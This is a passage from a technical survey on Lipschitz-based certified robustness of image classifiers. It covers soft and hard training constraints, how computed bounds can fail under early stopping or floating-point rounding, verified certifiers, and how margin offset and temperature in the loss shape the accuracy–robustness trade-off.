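Residual networks need another change, because adding two branches also adds their Lipschitz constants. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the branches, with trainable weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The only penalty on the last layer is weight decay, which penalises the squared weights.

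The paper reports accuracy under a one-step attack but no certificates. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the best Parseval network had 55.4% accuracy and the best ordinary network had 44.6% when the perturbation's norm was about 1% of the image's.

Parseval training did not help against a stronger attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and attacked it with 100 optimisation steps per image. At a perturbation size of 0.5, accuracy was 17.9% with Parseval training and 21.0% with weight decay alone. They attribute the failure to batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a factor that depends partly on trainable parameters. These factors can cancel the penalty's effect on the weight matrices, but a bound on the whole network includes them.

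### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues put such a bound into the loss. Their Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) adds √2 · ε · L to every score except that of the true class y, where ε is the training radius and L the current bound. Cross-entropy on the altered scores is

loss = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j − F_y + √2 · ε · L)).

The true class keeps the highest logit after this addition only if it led by more than √2 · ε · L beforehand, which is the condition for a certified radius above ε. For example, with two classes, a margin of 0.30, ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the addition is 0.20, so the true class still leads by 0.10 and the loss is 0.64. With L = 2, the addition is 0.40, so the true class falls behind by 0.10 and the loss rises to 0.74.

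The derivative of the loss with respect to L is √2 · ε · (1 − p), where p is the softmax probability of the true class after √2 · ε · L is added to the other logits. This derivative is close to zero for examples that meet the required margin easily, because their p is near 1, and close to √2 · ε for examples that miss it badly. The orthogonality penalty does not depend on the data in this way. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that a huge ε makes a constant function the best solution.

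At test time, the certified radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz bound computed accurately for the final weights. On SVHN, the LMT network had a certified radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images, and the other training methods gave no comparable guarantee. Its accuracy was 55.1% under the attack of size 0.5 and 96.4% on clean images, where the other methods scored about two points higher.

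### GloRo and the "not certified" class

The GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues have one more output than there are classes. The extra class, written ⊥, means "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

F_⊥(x) = the largest value of F_i(x) + ε · K_ij over all classes i other than j,

where K_ij bounds the Lipschitz constant of F_j − F_i. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to F_j, within distance ε. If F_j is larger than F_⊥, then F_j − F_i is larger than ε · K_ij for every i, and the pairwise certificate holds at radius ε. Otherwise ⊥ wins, or ties, and the network abstains.

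In the earlier worked example, three classes have scores 1.00, 0.70 and 0.67, and the pair constants are 1.2 and 1.4. At ε = 36/255, the two lower classes could reach 0.869 and 0.868, so ⊥ scores 0.869 and the top class remains the prediction. At ε = 72/255, they could reach 1.039 and 1.065, so ⊥ scores 1.065 and becomes the prediction. This agrees with the certified radius of 0.236, which lies between the two test radii.

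The extended network can be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, this loss penalises every training image that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. LMT raises the scores of all the wrong classes, including those whose decision boundaries are far from x, while GloRo adds a single score for the class most able to overtake the predicted one. Leino and colleagues often got better results with a loss that adds cross-entropy on the original scores to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the outputs of the extended and original networks. A larger λ gives certification more weight relative to clean accuracy.

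The extended network also satisfies a guarantee that covers all inputs at once. If its ⊥ score uses ε/2, any two inputs at most ε apart receive the same class unless one or both receive ⊥. This is because their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each, so if both receive an ordinary class, the midpoint must have the same class as both.

The K_ij change with every weight update, and computing them accurately each time would require many power iterations. Because the weights move only a little per step, GloRo starts from the previous step's vector and runs five iterations per update on CIFAR-10. It runs the iteration to convergence after each epoch and again for the final certificate.

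Training on CIFAR-10 took 800 epochs, with ε rising from zero to its full value over the first half. On Tiny-ImageNet, λ also rose, from 1.2 to 10. The training radius can be slightly larger than the test radius. On MNIST, for example, a model tested at 1.58 was trained at 1.74.

GloRo reached a CRA of 58.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.3% for box constraint propagation (BCP), a 2020 method that combines the product bound with a range of possible values for each unit. GloRo used MaxMin activations while BCP used ReLU, and a later comparison lists GloRo with ReLU at 49.3%, so much of the gain came from the activation. Hard-constrained networks of the time had similar CRAs, 58.7% for BCOP and 59.1% for Cayley layers, although Leino and colleagues warn that these figures come from papers with different architectures and data preparation.

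### A separate bound for each input

The product bound covers every pair of inputs, but a certificate at x only has to cover inputs within ε of x. Many ReLU units may stay at zero throughout that ball. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses these inactive units to obtain a smaller bound.

The method first computes an interval that contains every value a unit's input can take inside the ball. If the whole interval is at or below zero, the unit's output is constant there, so the method deletes the unit's row from the preceding weight matrix and its column from the following one. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the norms of the reduced matrices is at most the ordinary product bound.

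Huang and colleagues cap each ReLU at a trainable threshold to make more units constant. A unit whose interval lies entirely above the threshold then has a constant output too. Their example has two layers with weights diag(3, 2, 1), a cap of 1 after each, and a final layer that adds the three units. The product bound is 3 · 3 · √3 = 15.6. Around the input (1, −1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the first unit receives values between 2.7 and 3.3 and stays at the cap. The second receives values between −2.2 and −1.8 and stays at zero. Only the third unit varies in either layer, so the local bound is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1.

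The training loss mixes cross-entropy on the original scores with cross-entropy on worst-case scores, and the weight on the worst-case term rises from 0 to 1 during training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a further penalty encourages intervals on which a unit's output is constant. At test time, each image has its own bound, which holds only inside the ball used to compute the intervals. The certified radius is therefore only ε even when M/(√2 · L) is larger.

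With ReLU, this raised CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from BCP's 51.3% to 54.3% in the best of three runs (the average was 54.0%). Clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. Most of the benefit came from training with the local bound, since applying it to a network already trained with BCP raised CRA only to 51.8%. When tested with its product bound, the network trained with local bounds still had a CRA of 51.0%, almost as high as BCP's, and its clean accuracy was five points higher. Training took 70 seconds per epoch, against 26 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo.

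Leino and colleagues argued that a local bound is unnecessary in principle. If a two-class network certifies a finite set of points at radius ε using local Lipschitz constants, points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. One can then define a function whose value at x is the distance from x to the nearest boundary between differently labelled points, divided by ε, with the sign indicating the class. This function has a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε and certifies the same points.

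The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a function or that the product bound would be tight for it. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network had a global upper bound of 15.8, while searches around individual test images found an average local constant of 3.7. The searches may have missed steeper directions, but the gap is large enough that local bounds could help.

### Maximising the certified radius

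LMT and GloRo apply a fixed training radius to every example. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, instead reward a larger certified radius directly. They minimise cross-entropy plus λ · g(R), where g is a decreasing function and the second term applies only to correctly classified examples. R is a smooth version of the pairwise radius:

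R = −(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−t · (F_y − F_i)/K_yi).

R is never larger than the smallest quotient (F_y − F_i)/K_yi, and for C classes it is smaller by at most log(C − 1)/t. With the quotients 0.250 and 0.236 from the earlier example, R is 0.173 for t = 10 and 0.234 for t = 100. Unlike the plain minimum, R depends on all the rivals and has a gradient everywhere. The scale of the scores affects the cross-entropy term but not R or the certified radius.

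The method also needs good values for K_yi, since a loose bound makes the penalty suppress slopes that do no harm. Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the product bound by splitting ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. For a network W₁ ReLU(W₀x), the linear parts combine into one matrix, and the bound becomes

½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖.

The new bound cannot exceed the product bound, because ‖W₁W₀‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖. In the earlier example of two layers that multiply by (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), now with a ReLU between them, the product bound is 100 and the new bound is 50.5. With one hidden layer, the improvement can't exceed a factor of two, but it compounds in deeper networks. The number of norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, though parallel computation keeps the time roughly proportional to the depth.

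At test time, the certificate is the smallest ratio of a score difference to its pair constant, computed with the tighter bound. On the researchers' MNIST network, the average pair constant was 266 with the product bound and 64 with the tighter one. This comparison somewhat favours the tighter bound, because the network was optimised only for that bound. At radius 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images, while the tighter bound certified 63.4%.

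Fazlyab and colleagues claim a lead of 7.5 points over earlier work in that MNIST test. Their table lists GloRo at 50.1%, but Leino and colleagues reported 62.8% for GloRo with MaxMin, which would reduce the lead to 0.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new method certified 18.0%, below GloRo's 22.4%. That dataset's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, and the researchers name the number of pair constants as a limitation.

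The CIFAR-10 results were the strongest. The table compares percentages for networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers at a perturbation radius of 36/255. The figures for LMT, BCP and the ReLU version of GloRo come from the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

| Method | Activation | Bound used in training | Clean | CRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMT (2018) | ReLU | product bound | 63.1 | 38.1 |
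| GloRo (2021) | ReLU | product bound | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| BCP (2020) | ReLU | product bound and intervals | 65.7 | 51.3 |
| Local bounds (2021) | ReLU | reduced matrices, per input | 70.7 | 54.3 |
| Radius maximisation (2023) | ReLU | split ReLU, per pair of classes | 74.8 | 64.2 |
| GloRo (2021) | MaxMin | product bound | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| Local bounds (2021) | MaxMin | reduced matrices, per input | 77.4 | 60.7 |

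LMT and GloRo with ReLU both use the product bound, yet they differ by 11 points, so the form of the loss and the training schedule matter as well as the bound. The 2023 method changed both the loss and the bound, so its ten-point lead over local bounds with ReLU can't be credited to either alone. The best networks in the previous section have since surpassed all of these results, certifying more than 70% at this radius without extra data.

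### The certificate is as strict as with a hard constraint

The proof of r = M/(√2 · L) requires only the margin M at x and an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant, so it holds however the network was trained. The guarantee for a softly trained network with a computed bound of 15.8 is therefore as rigorous as the guarantee for an orthogonal network with a bound of 1.

The bound used during training can even be an underestimate without harming the guarantee, as long as the final bound is a true upper bound. Leino and colleagues use this to justify stopping the power iteration early. For the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose norm is 1.618, the power method starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 1, 1.581 and 1.617. The training loss can use the slightly low estimate of 1.581, but the certificate requires a value of at least 1.618.

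A poor estimate can nevertheless ruin the result. Huang and colleagues varied the power iteration in training while keeping the architecture the same:

| Power iteration during training | Clean | Accuracy under attack | CRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 iterations, random start | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 iterations, random start | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| 10 iterations, random start | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
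| 2 iterations, stored start | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

With two iterations from a random start, the norm estimates in the loss were far too low, so the loss barely penalised growth in the directions that the estimates missed. The network had the highest accuracy under attack of the four, but the accurate bound used at test time was so large that it certified almost nothing. Underestimating the norms in training lowered certified accuracy but produced no false certificates.

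The same reasoning applies to Parseval networks. Suppose 28 layers in a row each have a norm of 1.01. Their product bound is 1.32, so a certificate with L = 1.32 is valid. Using L = 1, on the assumption that the penalty has reached its target, would overstate every radius by 32%. A hard constraint supplies the bound before training and keeps it through any later fine-tuning. Soft training requires computing the bound for the final weights, and again whenever they change.

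### Mixed cases

Many networks combine the two approaches. A common design puts a hard constraint on the earlier layers, making each 1-Lipschitz, and leaves the last layer, with rows w_1, …, w_C, unconstrained. The certificate is simple because the pair constants are K_yj = ‖w_y − w_j‖. The whole network has no fixed Lipschitz bound, since the last layer's weights can grow without limit.

The loss determines whether the last layer has a soft constraint. The losses of LMT and GloRo contain its norms or pair constants, so they penalise larger weights. Plain cross-entropy contains neither, so it leaves the layer unconstrained. Multiplying the last layer by 100 then lowers the loss on every correctly classified example and changes no certified radius. BRONet mixes hard and soft constraints in the opposite order, with an initial convolution that only the loss controls, followed by orthogonal convolutions.

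Spectral normalisation with a scale s, W = s · θ/‖θ‖, gives the layer a norm of |s|. This is a hard constraint when s is fixed at 1. If s is trainable, the norm has no fixed upper limit, so the constraint is soft if the loss or a penalty includes s, and otherwise the norm is unconstrained.

Fazlyab and colleagues generalise the convex potential layer, a residual layer, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ, with a separate ρ for each layer. They do this because a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers can shrink distances too much. In a plain chain of layers with ReLU or MaxMin, however, multiplying layers by positive constants adds no new certificates, because one can move all the constants to the end by rescaling the biases, and there they multiply the margin and the bound equally. The constants still change the size of the scores during training, and therefore the loss.

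The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss of Losch and colleagues is a clear case of a soft constraint, because it divides the scores by the current bound K and also penalises K. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, is not a soft constraint because its loss does not include the bound, although it does lower the bound. Huang and colleagues found that it reduced the product bound of a CIFAR-10 network from 1.5 × 10⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁴. This was still too large, and the network's CRA was 0.0% even with local bounds.

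## When a computed bound is really a guarantee

The formula r = M/(√2 · L) gives a valid radius only if L is at least as large as the network's Lipschitz constant. A hard constraint alone doesn't ensure this. The proof that a layer is 1-Lipschitz assumes exact arithmetic and often infinitely many iterations, but software rounds numbers and stops after a finite number of steps. Spectral normalisation and CPL are hard constraints, yet they usually depend on the same power method as GloRo, whose constraint is soft. If the method underestimates a norm, the certificate is wrong in all three cases.

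### The power method errs from below

The power method approaches the norm from below because each estimate is a ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for some vector v, and the spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take.

Suppose W has singular values 2 and 1.8, and the starting vector has length 1 and equal weight on the two corresponding directions. The first estimate is √((2² + 1.8²)/2) = 1.903, about 5% too low. If ten layers have this error, the computed product bound is 621 instead of 1,024, so the certified radius is about 1.65 times too large. An image with a radius of 0.10 would be assigned 0.165 and would wrongly pass the test at 36/255.

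The inflated radius could still be correct by luck, because the product bound is often larger than the true Lipschitz constant. But nobody can rely on this gap without measuring it, and it disappears in networks of orthogonal layers, where the product bound is nearly exact.

With the same error, spectral normalisation produces a layer with norm 2/1.903 = 1.051, so ten layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.65, although the intended bound is 1. The effect is larger in CPL because it divides by the square of the estimate. Its most negative eigenvalue becomes 1 − 2 · (2/1.903)² = −1.21, so one layer can stretch distances by 21%, and ten layers by up to a factor of 6.7.

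Running the method to convergence before testing reduces the error, but the result is still an estimate. In the example, five more steps reduce the error in the radius from 65% to 11%, and ten more reduce it to 1.4%. Each step takes only two matrix-vector products, and the final weights need the calculation just once. However, if the starting vector had no weight on the strongest direction, every step would give 1.8 and a convergence check would wrongly pass. A random start makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

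A lower bound on a layer's Lipschitz constant can expose errors, because a value above 1 proves that the layer is not 1-Lipschitz. In the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the published code for ECO, a method that constructs orthogonal convolutions through the Fourier transform. Some layers failed, at least in the architecture the researchers used. The variance of the activations across a batch of images also rose from one layer to the next, which is impossible when every layer is 1-Lipschitz. The researchers left ECO out of their comparison.

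### Iterations and series that stop early

Stopping the Björck iteration early is less dangerous. Each pass maps a singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which lies between −1 and 1 for every σ from 0 to 2. So if the starting matrix's norm is at most 2, a single pass brings it to at most 1. Above 2 the bound fails, and 2.5, for example, becomes −4.06. Prach and colleagues report that three passes are often enough in training, with more at inference, for example 15. After three passes the layer may not yet be orthogonal and may shrink some signals, but the bound of 1 holds.

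Cutting off the exponential series can break the bound. For A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], the sum I + A + A²/2 is [[0.5, 1], [−1, 0.5]], which multiplies every length by 1.118. Ten such layers multiply lengths by 3.05. Adding the cubic term lowers the factor for one layer to 0.972, which is safely below 1, but stopping after the fifth power gives 1.0009, slightly above 1.

For a skew-symmetric A, the terms of the exponential series after the k-th power add up to a matrix of norm at most ‖A‖^(k+1)/(k+1)!. A certificate can therefore use 1 plus this number as the Lipschitz bound of a layer that stops at the k-th power. For ‖A‖ = 1 and k = 5, the bound is 1.0014. The certificate needs an upper bound on ‖A‖, and each additional term requires another convolution in SOC, during both training and inference.

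LipNeXt keeps the error small by applying the series to one update at a time. When the series stops after the squared term, each update can stretch a vector by at most 2 parts in 10 million. A thousand such updates could raise a matrix's norm by 0.02%. The reset at the end of each epoch removes this excess, so certification should take place after the last reset.

### Bounding the norm from above

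Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from the safe side. It starts with A₀ = W and repeats

A_k = A_{k−1}ᵀ · A_{k−1}.

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm ‖A_k‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It is therefore at least as large as the biggest singular value, ‖W‖ raised to the power 2^k, and taking the root gives

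‖W‖ ≤ ‖A_k‖_F^(1/2^k).

Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound quickly becomes tight. The table compares both methods for the matrix with singular values 2 and 1.8. The radii are for ten such layers and are shown relative to the radius computed from the exact norms.

| Further steps | Power method | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
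| 0 | 1.903 | 1.65 | 2.691 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.923 | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.942 | 1.34 | 2.092 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.958 | 1.24 | 2.021 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.970 | 1.16 | 2.002 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.979 | 1.11 | 2.00004 | 1.00 |

Stopping Gram iteration too soon makes the certified radius smaller than it could be, but cannot create a false certificate. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

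The row sums used in AOL's rescaling also bound the norm of an existing matrix without any iteration. ‖W‖ is at most the square root of the largest row sum of absolute values in WᵀW. For [[1, 1], [0, 1]], this bound is √3 ≈ 1.732, while the true norm is about 1.618. A few steps of Gram iteration would give a tighter bound. For a convolution with c channels and a k × k kernel, computing the sums takes on the order of c³k⁴ multiplications.

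### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The implementation of a sound method can still contain programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier for GloRo-trained networks in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about the code. They proved that the norms and pair constants the program computes are true upper bounds. They also proved that if the program certifies a vector of scores at radius ε, no perturbation up to that size can change the predicted class of any input that produces those scores.

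The program uses Gram iteration with exact fractions. To keep the numbers manageable, it rescales each matrix and cuts the entries to 16 decimal places, then adds a bound on the resulting error. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as given, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers networks of dense ReLU layers without biases, and it assumes the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

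The researchers found three flaws in GloRo's reference code, but these do not affect the theorem behind GloRo.

The most serious flaw is in the power method. To avoid division by zero, the code divides each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹. When a layer's weights are tiny, 10⁻⁹ can be larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at each step and the norm estimate is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

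Tobler and colleagues exploited this on MNIST. They trained an ordinary network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel and leave the true Lipschitz constants practically the same, but they make one layer's weights small enough to trigger the error. GloRo's code then reported a CRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images can be robust. Someone could publish such a network with a false claim of robustness, and checking it with GloRo's code would appear to confirm the claim.

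The code also mishandles ties. The score of ⊥ should account for every class except the predicted one, but the code leaves out every class with the highest score. If all scores are equal, no classes are left to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius even though it lies on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

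The third flaw is rounding. In a toy network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the code computed Lipschitz constants of exactly 0 and so certified every output at every radius.

All three flaws arise only with unusual weights or inputs. On normally trained GloRo networks, the verified certifier's CRA was lower than the original code's by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. The main drawback was the time needed to compute the bounds, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each output afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds.

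### Rounding inside the network

The verified program rounds safely, but the network it certifies normally runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether rounding in the network can invalidate a certificate. A network with rounding is not a Lipschitz function, because two arbitrarily close inputs can round to outputs a fixed distance apart.

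For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search at the usual test radii found none. He then changed the MNIST network by adding a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, and in exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the original signal. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the exact-arithmetic certifier certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on CIFAR-10 refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total.

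His remedy is to require a larger margin. An input passes at radius ε if, for every other class j,

F_y − F_j > ε · K_yj + E₀ + E_ε.

Here E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the score gap at x, and E_ε bounds it everywhere in the surrounding ball. Both come from following the error through the layers. Without biases, and ignoring very small terms, the error D_k after layer k is at most about

D_k = ‖W_k‖ · D_{k−1} + (n + 1) · u · ‖|W_k|‖ · r_{k−1},

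where n is the number of products in each sum, u is the largest relative rounding error (2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic), |W_k| contains the absolute values of the weights, and r_{k−1} bounds the length of the layer's input. So each layer can amplify the old error and adds a new one.

The table shows the CRA, in percent, of the same three networks under increasingly strict requirements. "Measured" means that Murray also ran the networks on each test image in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to replace some of the worst-case estimates.

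| Dataset | Radius | GloRo's code | Exact bounds | Rounding included | Rounding included, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where accounting for rounding removes more than half of the CRA. The rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin needed for the Lipschitz part grows only with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image vector is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for images of handwritten characters. Network size does not explain the difference, since a network of the same design lost only 0.8 points on the handwritten characters.

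Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic, adding a proven bound on the rounding error. This cut the calculation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds and gave almost identical bounds. He checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that applies it.

### Low-precision training

Rounding matters more for designs that gain their speed from 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a format with only eight significant binary digits. Training LiResNet on ImageNet in bfloat16 was unreliable because numbers occasionally became too large for the format, so they used 32-bit arithmetic instead.

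An orthogonal matrix is generally no longer orthogonal after rounding to bfloat16. For example, a rotation by 30° has entries of 0.5 and 0.866, and bfloat16 rounds 0.866 to 0.8672, which raises the norm from 1 to 1.001. The billion-parameter LipNeXt has 32 blocks, each applying three orthogonal matrices. If all 96 had this error, the product bound would be 1.10, and a certificate based on L = 1 would overstate the radius by 10%. Brau and colleagues note more generally that with low-precision training, whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

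The additional rounding during execution is harder to cover. Murray's bounds are useful only when n · u is far below 1, and his program rejects a network if n · u reaches 1. The billion-parameter LipNeXt has a width of 4,096, and a sum of that many products gives n · u = 16 in bfloat16. Even in float16, which is more precise, his method certified none of the test inputs for any network. His search found false certificates in float16 only at radii below 0.01, so this result does not mean that they are common there. Many processors also reduce the error by adding 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which his analysis does not yet model.

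A network trained in low precision can still get a sound certificate later. One can convert the final weights to a more precise format, make them orthogonal again, compute upper bounds on their norms and run the network in that format. In Murray's tests, running the network in 64-bit precision did not reduce certified accuracy, but it takes more memory and computation. The certificate also applies to the 64-bit network, not to a faster 16-bit copy.

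## Margin offset and temperature: how the training loss sets the trade-off

The certified radius is M/(√2 · L), and even a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant L settles only the denominator. The margin M has to come from the training loss. For example, a constant function is 1-Lipschitz, but its margin is zero everywhere. Brau and colleagues note that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

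*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off for a 1-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. When trained for accuracy alone on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the network classified 92.1% of pixels correctly, against 94.4% for the same architecture without the constraint, but its margins were too small for useful certificates. Training with a different temperature, a parameter of the loss, gave a network with a guaranteed pixel accuracy of 81.8% under any perturbation of the whole image up to length 0.1.

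### Margins come at each other's expense

Suppose there are two classes, and let f be the difference between their scores, so that the sign of f gives the predicted class. Let y be 1 or −1, depending on the true class. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the signed margin y · f(x) is the certified radius of a correctly classified input, and it is negative for a misclassified one. For two inputs x and x′ from different classes, y′ = −y, and therefore

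y · f(x) + y′ · f(x′) = y · (f(x) − f(x′)) ≤ ‖x − x′‖.

The sum of the two signed margins cannot exceed the distance between the inputs. If one input has a radius of more than half that distance, the other must have less than half. Brau and colleagues describe the losses for Lipschitz networks as policies for allocating a fixed budget of margin.

Six points on a line illustrate the trade-off. They lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their classes are A, A, B, A, B and B. Two possible choices of f are both 1-Lipschitz. The first is the distance to the nearest boundary between the classes (at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5), with a positive sign for A and a negative sign for B. The second is the straight line f(x) = 2.5 − x, which has a single boundary at 2.5 and misclassifies the points at 2 and 3.

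| Function | Clean accuracy | CRA at 0.5 | CRA at 1 | Average signed margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed distance | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Straight line | 67% | 67% | 67% | 1.17 |

The straight line sacrifices two points in the middle and gains margin on the other four. Neither function is better in general, so the loss has to determine which one training approaches.

### The AOL loss

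Prach and Lampert train their AOL networks with a loss that has two adjustable parameters, a margin offset u and a temperature t:

loss = t · crossentropy(softmax((F(x) − u · e_y)/t), y),

where e_y is the vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The loss subtracts u from the true class's score, divides all scores by t, applies ordinary cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. Written out, it is

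loss = t · log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp((F_j − F_y + u)/t)).

At t = 1, this loss is the same as that of Lipschitz-margin training with u in place of √2 · ε · L, because lowering one score by u has the same effect on the softmax as raising all the others by u. In a 1-Lipschitz network, L is fixed at 1, so the offset for a training radius ε is the constant √2 · ε. Prach and Lampert use u = √2, which corresponds to a training radius of 1.

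The temperature t determines how sharply the loss separates margins above u from those below it. As t approaches 0, the loss approaches the hinge loss, max(0, u − M), which is zero for every example with a margin of at least u. A higher t makes the transition more gradual.

The gradient makes this easier to see. With two classes, a small increase in the margin M lowers the loss at the rate

w = 1/(1 + exp((M − u)/t)).

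This gradient weight w measures how strongly an example influences training. It lies between 0 and 1 because the factor t in front of the cross-entropy cancels the 1/t that differentiation produces. It is one half when M = u and falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the margin rises from u − 2t to u + 2t.

For example, suppose a 1-Lipschitz binary score f with no offset classifies one training point correctly by 0.5 and another wrongly by 0.1. At t = 1, their weights in the gradient are 0.378 and 0.525. The correct point has almost three quarters as much influence as the misclassified one, so training keeps pushing easy points further from the boundary at the expense of points near it. At t = 0.05, the weights are 0.00005 and 0.88, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the misclassified point.

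The next table adds a third point, correct by 0.1, and an offset of 36/255 = 0.141. (The offset needs no √2 here because f is itself the difference of two scores.)

| Offset u | Temperature t | Correct by 0.5 | Correct by 0.1 | Wrong by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 0.141 | 1 | 0.411 | 0.510 | 0.560 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 0.141 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.695 | 0.992 |

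The third point is classified correctly but not certified at 36/255. At the low temperature, the offset raises its weight from 0.119 to 0.695, so it now influences training almost as much as the misclassified point. At t = 1, the same offset makes little difference because it is small compared with the width of the transition. The size of an offset can therefore be interpreted only alongside the temperature.

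Prach and Lampert set the default temperature to 1/4 so that the gradient stays close to its maximum for any example with a margin below 0.5. With u = √2, the weight in the two-class case is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at a margin of 1.41 and 0.09 at a margin of 2.

They also trained their smallest CIFAR-10 network with five settings of the loss. The table lists the results in percent, along with the training radius u/√2.

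| Training radius | t | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy falls with every step down the table, by almost 32 points in all. CRA rises and then falls, and it peaks further down the table for larger test radii. For each of the four test radii, the best of the five training radii is larger than the test radius. Moving from the second row to the third lowers clean accuracy by 7.0 points and barely changes CRA at 36/255, but it raises CRA at 108/255 by 14.9 points. If a paper reported only clean accuracy and CRA at 36/255, the third setting would look worse than the second. The last row has lower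 CRA than the fourth at every test radius, so the trade-off doesn't continue indefinitely.

Because u and t change in proportion, this experiment cannot separate their effects. Multiplying both by 4 gives the same loss, up to a constant factor, as dividing all the scores by 4 and leaving u and t unchanged. The five settings are therefore equivalent to training the same network with five different Lipschitz bounds under one fixed loss.

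### Temperature between the two extremes

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) varied the temperature without an offset. They multiplied the scores by τ, which is 1/t in the notation used here, so a high τ means a low temperature. Their loss also lacks the factor t in front, which makes the gradient grow with τ. To compensate, they halved the learning rate whenever they doubled τ.

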